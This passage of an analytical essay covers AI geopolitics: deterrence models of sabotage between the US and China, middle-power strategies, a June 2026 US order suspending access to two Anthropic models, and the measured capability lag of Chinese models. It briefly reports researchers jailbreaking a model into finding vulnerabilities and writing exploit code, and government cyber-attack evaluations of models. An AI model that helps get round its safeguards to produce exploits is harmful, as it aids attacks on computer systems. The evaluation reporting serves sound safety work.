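Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation easier, since a state that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Suppose each state cooperates until the other sabotages, and then sabotages for ever. Let d be the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 4 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is the better choice as long as d is at least 1/3. With the wonder weapon, cheating is worth 10 in the first year instead of 4, and d has to be at least 7/9, so leaders must care much more about the future. If the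 weapon lets its owner win for good, the victim never gets to punish it, and no value of d makes cooperation the better choice. This may be why repetition intensifies competition in Root's model. The option of a pre-emptive strike intensifies it further, because a state that waits risks losing its chance to respond.

The result changes only when Root adds cumulative risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AI, AI that pursues unintended goals, or the spread of dangerous systems to others, which could make it worthwhile for the two to cooperate on nonproliferation. Suppose, in the original table, that sabotage by either side leads to a secretive and careless race, with an expected harm of 2 to each country. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. But if the rival sabotages, sabotaging too brings −1, more than the −2 from cooperating. Each state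 therefore wants to cooperate if it expects the other to do so, and to sabotage otherwise.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman were among the first to describe the AI race this way, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the conditions under which self-interest would lead two states to pause. In a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would cooperate if it knew that China would too, so inspections and other evidence of restraint are much more valuable.

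Shared danger does not always have this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the expected damage from a catastrophe has no influence on when a state deploys AGI. In that model, the loser of the race is completely dominated and cannot retaliate, and waiting does not lower the risk because the rival goes ahead anyway. The disagreement with Root is therefore about whether one country's restraint makes the world safer. It might if the rival is racing mainly out of fear, or if most of the danger comes from haste.

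Root's results support only part of the two-power view. They give a reason to expect sabotage, but MAIM is supposed to work by threat alone, and in the early games the states carry out the sabotage and both end up poorer. The states also choose between only two options, which leaves out most of the steps on an escalation ladder. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes building nuclear weapons, which can be a prisoner's dilemma, from using them, which brings retaliation. Developing AI and attacking a rival's data centres may differ in the same way.

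### Averting attacks on AI projects

Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection is about preventing the attacks that MAIM relies on. He sorts the options into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can defend, conceal or harden its data centres, or spread its AI industry across enough sites that no single loss is crippling. It has to do most of this in advance, spending money and slowing its own progress. It also has to protect a great deal, since an attacker can pick whatever weak point remains. Some attacks take so few resources that they are worth trying even with little chance of success.

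The threat of punishment deters an attack if the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain. The United States and China already have large armed forces, so relying on this threat may be cheaper than guarding every laboratory. Destroying an equal share of the attacker's AI industry might not be enough, though, because a state losing the race could gladly accept the exchange. The victim would have to threaten something worse, which may not be believable as a response to a small or ambiguous attack. Threats are also less likely to deter an attacker that expects to remain unidentified.

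Reassurance is meant to make peace look better to the rival. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because it saw its alternatives as desperate, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. The United States could offer to exchange technology or be more open about its projects. It could even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, so that China would have less need to strike early. Mueller notes that this would be difficult because the infrastructure is large and mostly belongs to private companies.

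A state can't fully pursue all three aims. Hardening a data centre reduces the vulnerability that might reassure a rival, and sharing technology can make the rival better able to attack. Mueller favours measures that do little harm to the other aims, such as building resilience and getting better at identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, because fear of it could provoke an attack even if the potential turned out to be small.

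Overall, he is less worried than Hendrycks and Khoja. Wars between states are rare even though hostility is common, and leaders tend to avoid large risks they are aware of. China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States make the breakthroughs, then copy them and try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to steal.

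In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) turn some of these ideas into a strategy for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

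Mazarr proposes a similar approach called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related threats. He does not expect promises alone to overcome the lack of trust between the two governments.

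Under these strategies, both countries harden their projects so that neither can stop the other. Unlike under MAIM, the balance then depends on the follower being able to withstand whatever the leader develops. Mazarr thinks it could, because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce much of its practical advantage. If recursive self-improvement could instead produce overwhelming weapons within months, resilience might fail and the ability to sabotage the leader would matter much more. The choice between MAIM and these strategies therefore depends on how fast AI will progress, the same uncertainty that underlies the disagreement over whether a lead would bring dominance.

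### The Two Moonshots exercise

Models and doctrines rest on the assumption that governments can recognise when to act. RAND has studied how people might respond in a series of crisis simulations called "Day After AGI". According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, there have been hundreds of these exercises, intended for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots.

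Participants advised the US president under the guidance of a simulated National Security Advisor. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support and claimed to have crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI. Participants had to work out what this meant for national security, discuss options their staffs presented and recommend a course of action.

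Participants first had to decide whether the technical claims about the Chinese timetable and the company's system were true. They also debated how China could endanger American security by reaching AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants were more willing to consider options that could destabilise relations with China if they thought the advantage would be large.

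Opinions about safety also affected what participants recommended. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or accelerating American work. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China. This fits the difference between Root's earlier and later games, where shared danger changes what each side wants. But the same intelligence could lead to opposite policies depending on which advisers were present, which would make it hard for Beijing to predict Washington's response. Everyone in the exercise advised the American president, so it provides no direct evidence about how Chinese leaders would choose.

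Several participants also made recommendations that had little to do with deterrence, often proposing capital investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. A government that responds to news of a rival project by speeding up its own may never threaten sabotage, and two governments doing this could stay level for a while just by racing.

### What remains for everyone else

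A balance between the United States and China would leave the European Union, India and Africa with little say. The two powers would decide which AI projects were intolerable and what inspections to allow, and a country without a frontier project could not offer to limit one in exchange for concessions. It could still suffer if the arrangement failed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, and nearly everyone who uses AI depends on chips made in Taiwan.

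Good relations between the two powers could also disadvantage other countries. Root thinks the two could cooperate on nonproliferation, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop advanced chips and AI capabilities from spreading uncontrolled. To India or an African government, such an agreement could look like two leading states keeping a valuable technology to themselves. India refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on similar grounds, because the treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else.

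However, countries other than the United States and China may also be able to sabotage AI projects. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay setting out the MAIM argument, argues that Russia has little chance of reaching superintelligence first but might still threaten to disrupt an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states with weak AI programmes might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. Any state with capable hackers or long-range missiles could therefore affect the balance, and a deal between the United States and China would not bind such a state.

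Other countries may also have something the two rivals want. Mueller suggests spreading AI capacity among allies so that an attack on one country would do less damage. Countries hosting the data centres would then have some influence over how the United States used them. He also thinks a multinational AI project without China might reassure Beijing if America's partners seemed likely to restrain it. European governments could ask for a share in decisions in return for taking part.

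States outside both camps could try to bargain with each. India did this during the Cold War, when it received American food aid and Soviet help building its steelworks at Bhilai. To do the same with AI, a country would need to have minerals, energy, customers or skilled workers that both powers wanted, and be able to change suppliers without severely damaging its own economy. It would also need the rivalry to continue, because the United States and China would have less reason to compete for its favour if they reached an understanding with each other.

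## The view that power will spread to adopters and coalitions

Countries that never build a frontier model can still use AI that others have built. Some analysts think that in the long run using AI well will matter more than inventing it, and that neither the United States nor China will dominate. They point to the history of earlier technologies and to the possibility that middle powers acting together could resist demands from either superpower.

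### Ding's diffusion argument

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that long-run growth comes from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, and that nations rise by adopting them across many industries, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the IMF. Ding rejects the theory of "leading sectors", in which a state rises by being first into a few new industries and dominating them.

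Adoption is slow because each industry has to reorganise around the technology. American factories began buying electric motors in the 1880s, but many only replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their floors. Such changes take large numbers of ordinary engineers who understand both the technology and the business. Ding calls the training and institutions that produce them "skill infrastructure", and he expects a country with more of it to pull ahead even if the breakthrough happened elsewhere.

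A rough calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how a country that adopts AI widely could gain more from it than the country that invented it. If the inventing country's AI makes its users 30% more productive but only a fifth of the economy uses it, total output rises by about 6%. If an older model in another country makes users only 20% more productive but half the economy uses it, output rises by 10%.

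Ding's most recent historical case is Japan, which led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected it to overtake the United States in the 1990s. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, Ding argues that it didn't because the United States was better at putting computers into ordinary workplaces, since it had far more software engineers and computer scientists. Japan's property and stock market crash at the start of the 1990s also held it back, so the case fits Ding's theory but doesn't prove it.

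The theory explains how one country overtakes another, but does not by itself predict a multipolar world. Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to develop the skills that AI needs. However, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Beijing's tighter control over its technology sector lets it spread AI more efficiently. For power to spread more widely, several regions would have to adopt AI well at about the same time. That is more likely if they don't need the best models, and WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping.

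Ding's argument may also be weaker for AI than for electricity. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent might be able to study a company's records, write the software the company needs and train its staff. Skilled engineers would then be less of an advantage. If AI agents could install AI in half of each economy in the example above, the inventor would gain 15% and the other country still only 10%. A country with few engineers would benefit too, but it would need enough compute to run the agents, and most of the world's compute is in the United States.

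The strength of this objection depends on what slows adoption. AI can replace a missing programmer more easily than it can change a law, persuade patients to trust a diagnosis or bring electricity to a village. Chatham House gives the example of Indonesia, which has over 280 million people and a big digital economy but is short of skilled workers and has only moderate internet access. AI might help with the skills shortage, but Indonesians without an internet connection could not use it.

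### The June 2026 cut-off

Countries that adopt AI without building it also depend on whoever supplies the models. Advocates of greater independence have a recent example of what can go wrong. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

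Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it.

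The government was worried about "jailbreaks", ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, most of what the order denied foreigners was available elsewhere.

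Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. The letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covers "deemed exports", the release of technology to foreigners already in the United States. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

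Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to provide staff to help test them. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Foreign customers had to accept whatever terms the US government and the company agreed on.

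The episode is good evidence that the US government can withdraw a model within hours, without warning and on grounds of nationality. It is weaker evidence that the government would use such a threat to extract concessions from an ally. Officials cited a security flaw and lifted the order after 18 days. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few hospitals or factories could have come to rely on it. Losing a model that a country had used for years would do much more damage.

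A future order could also be easier for Washington to impose. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, a company could have kept serving Americans in June and cut off only foreigners. The government would then have had fewer complaints from American customers and less reason to back down.

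### Four approaches to sovereign AI

The Chatham House paper, published four months before the cut-off, describes four approaches for countries that cannot match the superpowers but don't want to give in to them entirely.

| Approach | What the state builds | What it gets from abroad | What it shares or offers | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | One or two parts of the AI supply chain that others need | Most other layers, with long-term access to models written into contracts | Its specialised product | It backs the wrong niche, or a foreign company buys its best firm | Netherlands |
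| Align | Enough expertise to run and check foreign systems | One superpower's models and infrastructure | Energy, location or access to its market | The superpower's priorities change | United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| Share | Data centres, models and research, jointly with partners | What the group cannot make, with members bargaining together | Compute, skilled people and common purchasing rules | Members fail to agree | EU |
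| Hedge | Its own systems for defence and essential services | Interchangeable products from several countries | Little, beyond its custom | High costs, and suspicion from every supplier | Japan |

In June, hedging would have helped most, because a government that could switch suppliers would have lost little. Alignment would not have helped, because the order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Chatham House recommends that aligned states get written guarantees of access that state when either side may suspend the arrangement. Such a guarantee might have obliged Washington to consult its allies first, though it is unclear how an ally could have enforced it.

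A specialist country could threaten to withhold its own product in return, but only if it keeps control of that product. Britain lost control of the AI laboratory DeepMind when Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million, a sale Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss. Even a country that makes something indispensable may not be free to decide who gets it, because foreign rules can restrict its sales. US export controls, for example, cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

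The best approach also depends on what the superpowers want from AI. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, a July 2025 essay, the policy analyst Anton Leicht considers three possibilities, including one where both superpowers treat AI as a weapon and one where both treat it more like oil. In the first, they will share their best systems only with trusted partners, so a middle power would have to pick a side, make itself too useful to cut off and prove that it can protect models and chips from theft. In the second, they will want to sell AI, and a middle power mainly needs a way to earn the money to buy it, such as minerals, useful data or strong manufacturing. It could buy from both sides, and Leicht thinks this world might be the most stable.

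In Leicht's most difficult case, the United States restricts its AI while China sells or gives away its own. A middle power would then have to choose between the best models on strict American terms and slightly worse Chinese ones that cost much less. If it chose the Chinese models and the restricted American systems later proved vital to its security, it might not be able to switch to them.

Leicht thought the American AI Action Plan, published the same day as his essay, leaned towards selling AI widely. Less than a year later, the same administration barred every foreigner from two American models. A middle power therefore can't safely plan for only one of Leicht's three worlds, which is a good reason to hedge if it has the money and engineers.

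### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have specialised in energy and data centres. They have cheap fossil fuels and plenty of capital, both of which AI companies need. The UAE became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme. It gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for investment and access to advanced models. Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal.

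According to Chatham House, energy could plausibly become the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even for the United States, and may give middle powers their strongest bargaining position. But energy suppliers are much easier to replace than ASML. Canada, Sweden and Finland all have clean, fairly cheap electricity and cool climates that lower the cost of running data centres. An American company that could not agree terms in Abu Dhabi could build elsewhere, though perhaps later and at greater expense.

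The UAE also still depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for its Stargate site. If Washington cut off the supply of chips, the Emiratis would still have electricity and buildings but could not keep the data centre up to date. They could retaliate against the American companies that had invested there. Chatham House advises countries to secure technology and access when they align, which makes sense because a company has more choice of location before it builds than afterwards.

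### Modular sovereignty and Noetra

Europe, Japan and South Korea could have more influence if they combined their strengths. Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups of countries that trust each other and are good at different things. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, "modular sovereignty". Member countries would jointly pay for things that need scale, such as large training runs, compute and energy. Each would control the applications it built on them, and could still buy American technology and use open-weight Chinese models.

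Brookings recommends that the coalition focus on industrial AI, meaning robots and other systems that run machinery, because American companies are less dominant there than in general-purpose models. China is already ahead, with 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, so the coalition could not hope to compete on price. Brookings suggests focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a government may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is. Factories could each do part of the training for a shared model on their own premises, so they would not have to hand their data to competitors.

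The money would come partly from binding public procurement. Governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as defence and telecommunications to suppliers from the coalition, and open their tenders to one another's companies. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them and use data from early customers to improve its product. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres.

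Airbus, the aircraft maker, shows that European countries can build a successful company together. It had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivering its aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a later European attempt at shared cloud infrastructure, was organized as a standards association with little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American providers. Brookings therefore proposes starting with a few governments and companies working on one project, and giving members access to shared technology according to what they contribute.

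Japan already has a candidate for that project in Noetra, which is developing AI models for robots. Noetra has investment from 44 companies and organisations, and Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are among the participants in its research. It can draw on decades of data and experience from Japanese factories, which American and Chinese companies would find hard to copy. But its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, so Noetra will depend on an American supplier and American export rules.

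Once Noetra has its processors, an American order could not switch them off as easily as it switched off Fable 5, which users reached over the internet. But it could stop Noetra from replacing them or buying more. If world compute kept growing at its recent pace, a cluster that stayed the same size would have less than a tenth of its original share after two years. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, developing Japanese and Korean alternatives and keeping open-weight models in reserve, but accepts that none of this would close the gap in compute.

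South Korea shows that a middle power can at least build notable AI models. Its science ministry counts eight South Korean models from 2025 in Epoch AI's list of notable models, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Korean companies also make much of the memory that American AI chips need, while Europe and Japan supply lithography machines and chipmaking materials. Chatham House sees such products as leverage. Brookings would rather not use them to apply pressure, because that could start the confrontation it wants to avoid. It hopes mutual dependence will make everyone more careful, but the United States may not be very careful if it never expects its suppliers to use their leverage.

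The plan also needs far more money than its members have found. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible existing sources could provide tens of billions. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour one another's suppliers, with exceptions for security. The United States might respond by attaching conditions to chip sales or using its military alliances to discourage countries from joining. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership that many of them already belong to, may also make a separate coalition harder to form. Katja Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, is more hopeful about the money because she thinks higher defence spending and governments' desire for their own technology could start a shift towards a multipolar AI market.

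Modular sovereignty is meant to give members enough choice that they can depend on foreign AI without having to obey foreign governments. This could help preserve a balance of power, because threatening to cut off a country's AI achieves little if the country can switch to something else. Even if it worked, it would not create a third superpower, and Brookings does not claim that it would. It also would not stop a state with a decisive military advantage.

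### If the frontier moves out of reach

All these plans depend on having enough time to carry them out. Many leaders of AI laboratories think that models will keep improving predictably as they use more data and compute. Segal writes that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics. Noetra plans its first major model for around fiscal year 2028 and a model for robots for around 2030. A coalition could therefore finish its first products just as the leading systems become far more capable.

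Recursive self-improvement would make lagging behind the frontier much worse. Brookings already sees a high risk of middle powers falling "irretrievably behind". Suppose a country relies on open-weight models six months behind the frontier, roughly the gap that Leicht described in 2025. If AI capability doubles every six months, the best models are twice as capable as the ones it uses. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, so the country could adopt AI very well and still be using badly outdated models.

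Using a weaker AI system than another country does might not matter for many purposes. A hospital whose AI diagnoses patients well is no worse off if another country has a better system. But an exporter might suffer if its competitors use the better system, and an army would suffer if its attackers used it in a cyberattack. The case for adopters is therefore stronger on living standards than on security or relative power.

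Middle powers could also lose their cheapest fallback, the models China publishes. Leicht warns that if advanced models became too easy to misuse, even China might have to stop publishing some of them. Countries could keep running the Chinese models they already had, but those would fall further behind the frontier every month, and the countries would need new models of their own much sooner than Noetra or the EU plans to have them.

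## How far the United States leads China and how long a lead lasts

In 2026, the best Chinese AI models did about as well on tests as the best American models did roughly half a year earlier. This lead is shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. But at the software doubling time Sytsma cites, it still makes American AI about twice as capable as Chinese AI. Whether the lead grows depends largely on how cheaply China can keep catching up, how many chips it can get and how much AI research AI can do.

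### Measured delays

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only the skills needed for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for cyber skills.

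| Source | Models behind | Tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
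| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, but the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and an open model needed to come out ahead in only 5% of them to count as having caught up. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the other model's, the figure would be six months.

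The gap averaged 8 index points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This suggests a delay similar to that measured by the stricter test.

Both figures may still be too low. Leading American companies do not always release their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the extra gap on private tests may be artificial, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as the developers do.

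Estimates of how far a single model lags can vary widely with the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models from about two months earlier. On short cyber tasks, UK AISI found it comparable to a model from five months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind on a set of benchmarks chosen in advance, some of them private. It scored within 3 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI's overall scores imply that if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

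UK AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did as well as the best models from February. The models also had to attack simulated company networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because the test used few networks. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap had narrowed.

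A four-month delay means that the follower has just matched an American model that is four months old. It doesn't predict how long the follower will take to match the leader's current models. In April 2026, two newer American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and Chinese companies would have to repeat those jumps to keep the delay at four months.

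Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, did not manage this. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Given 41 software flaws to exploit, it never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

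Other estimates from late 2026 vary widely. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the US lead on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Such a small gap is hard to interpret because models that already do well on a test have little room to differ in score. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag may reach nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, which is close to Epoch AI's long-run average and more credible than a figure from any one benchmark.

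### How followers catch up

The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours. World compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 16-fold increase takes about 2.3 years. China therefore has roughly the compute the United States had more than two years ago, but its models are only about half a year behind. The comparison is rough because much of this compute serves customers instead of training models. Even so, Chinese developers must be making up for much of the shortage in other ways.

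Developers that are behind can use methods others have published, and even an unpublished method becomes easier to find once a rival has shown that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, with a description of its training.

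Training also takes less computation as methods improve. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train. Its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, GPT-5 would still have taken more computation than Kimi K2.5.

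A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese developers with training data. But the committee was arguing for penalties, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability comes from distillation. Some of the progress also came from Chinese developers' own inventions, such as those that let DeepSeek save on chips.

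Distillation leaves the follower dependent on the leader. A Chinese company can't query a model that its American developer keeps private, and copying another model's answers is a poor way to surpass it. This dependence matters for the argument that the United States can't safely slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That would be true if Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. If most of their progress came from distillation, an American pause would slow them too, and the United States would stay ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests.

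### Scarce compute and automated research

A shortage of compute limits both how many ideas researchers can try and how large a model they can train. It may also be becoming a greater handicap. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. In post-training, a model that has already learned from a large body of text practises specialised tasks. Post-training also requires custom-made data and exercises, and China's industry for producing them is at a very early stage.

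AI systems that could do research themselves would make chips even more valuable, because each extra chip could run another researcher. With equally good software, the United States could run 16 times as many AI researchers as China. Its progress would be less than 16 times as fast, because the researchers would duplicate some of each other's work and compete with experiments for chips. Suppose it were four times as fast, the two countries started level, and China could not copy anything. After one year, China would be where the United States had been nine months earlier. The leader could also use its improvements internally for months before releasing a product for others to study.

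Public measurements do not yet show automated research compounding quickly. American companies already use AI to write code and help with experiments, but Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. If research were compounding quickly, the line should curve upwards. China's delay should also be growing, unless Chinese companies were speeding up just as much, but most recent estimates of the delay are close to the average since 2023.

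This evidence has weaknesses. The index covers only models with enough public test results, so faster progress inside a company would show up late. One index point may also represent more research effort today than it did two years ago. The sudden jumps in cyber ability in April 2026 suggest that progress can speed up in one field without much effect on a broad average, but they do not show that automated research was the cause.

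### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has tried to limit China's compute since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that exchanged data more slowly, to stay outside the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to prevent resale to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

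US policy has both tightened and loosened since then. Nvidia made another weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rules banned chip exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention the sale of computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre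 capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule. It gave close allies almost unrestricted access to American technology and gave China none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national limits on computing power, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

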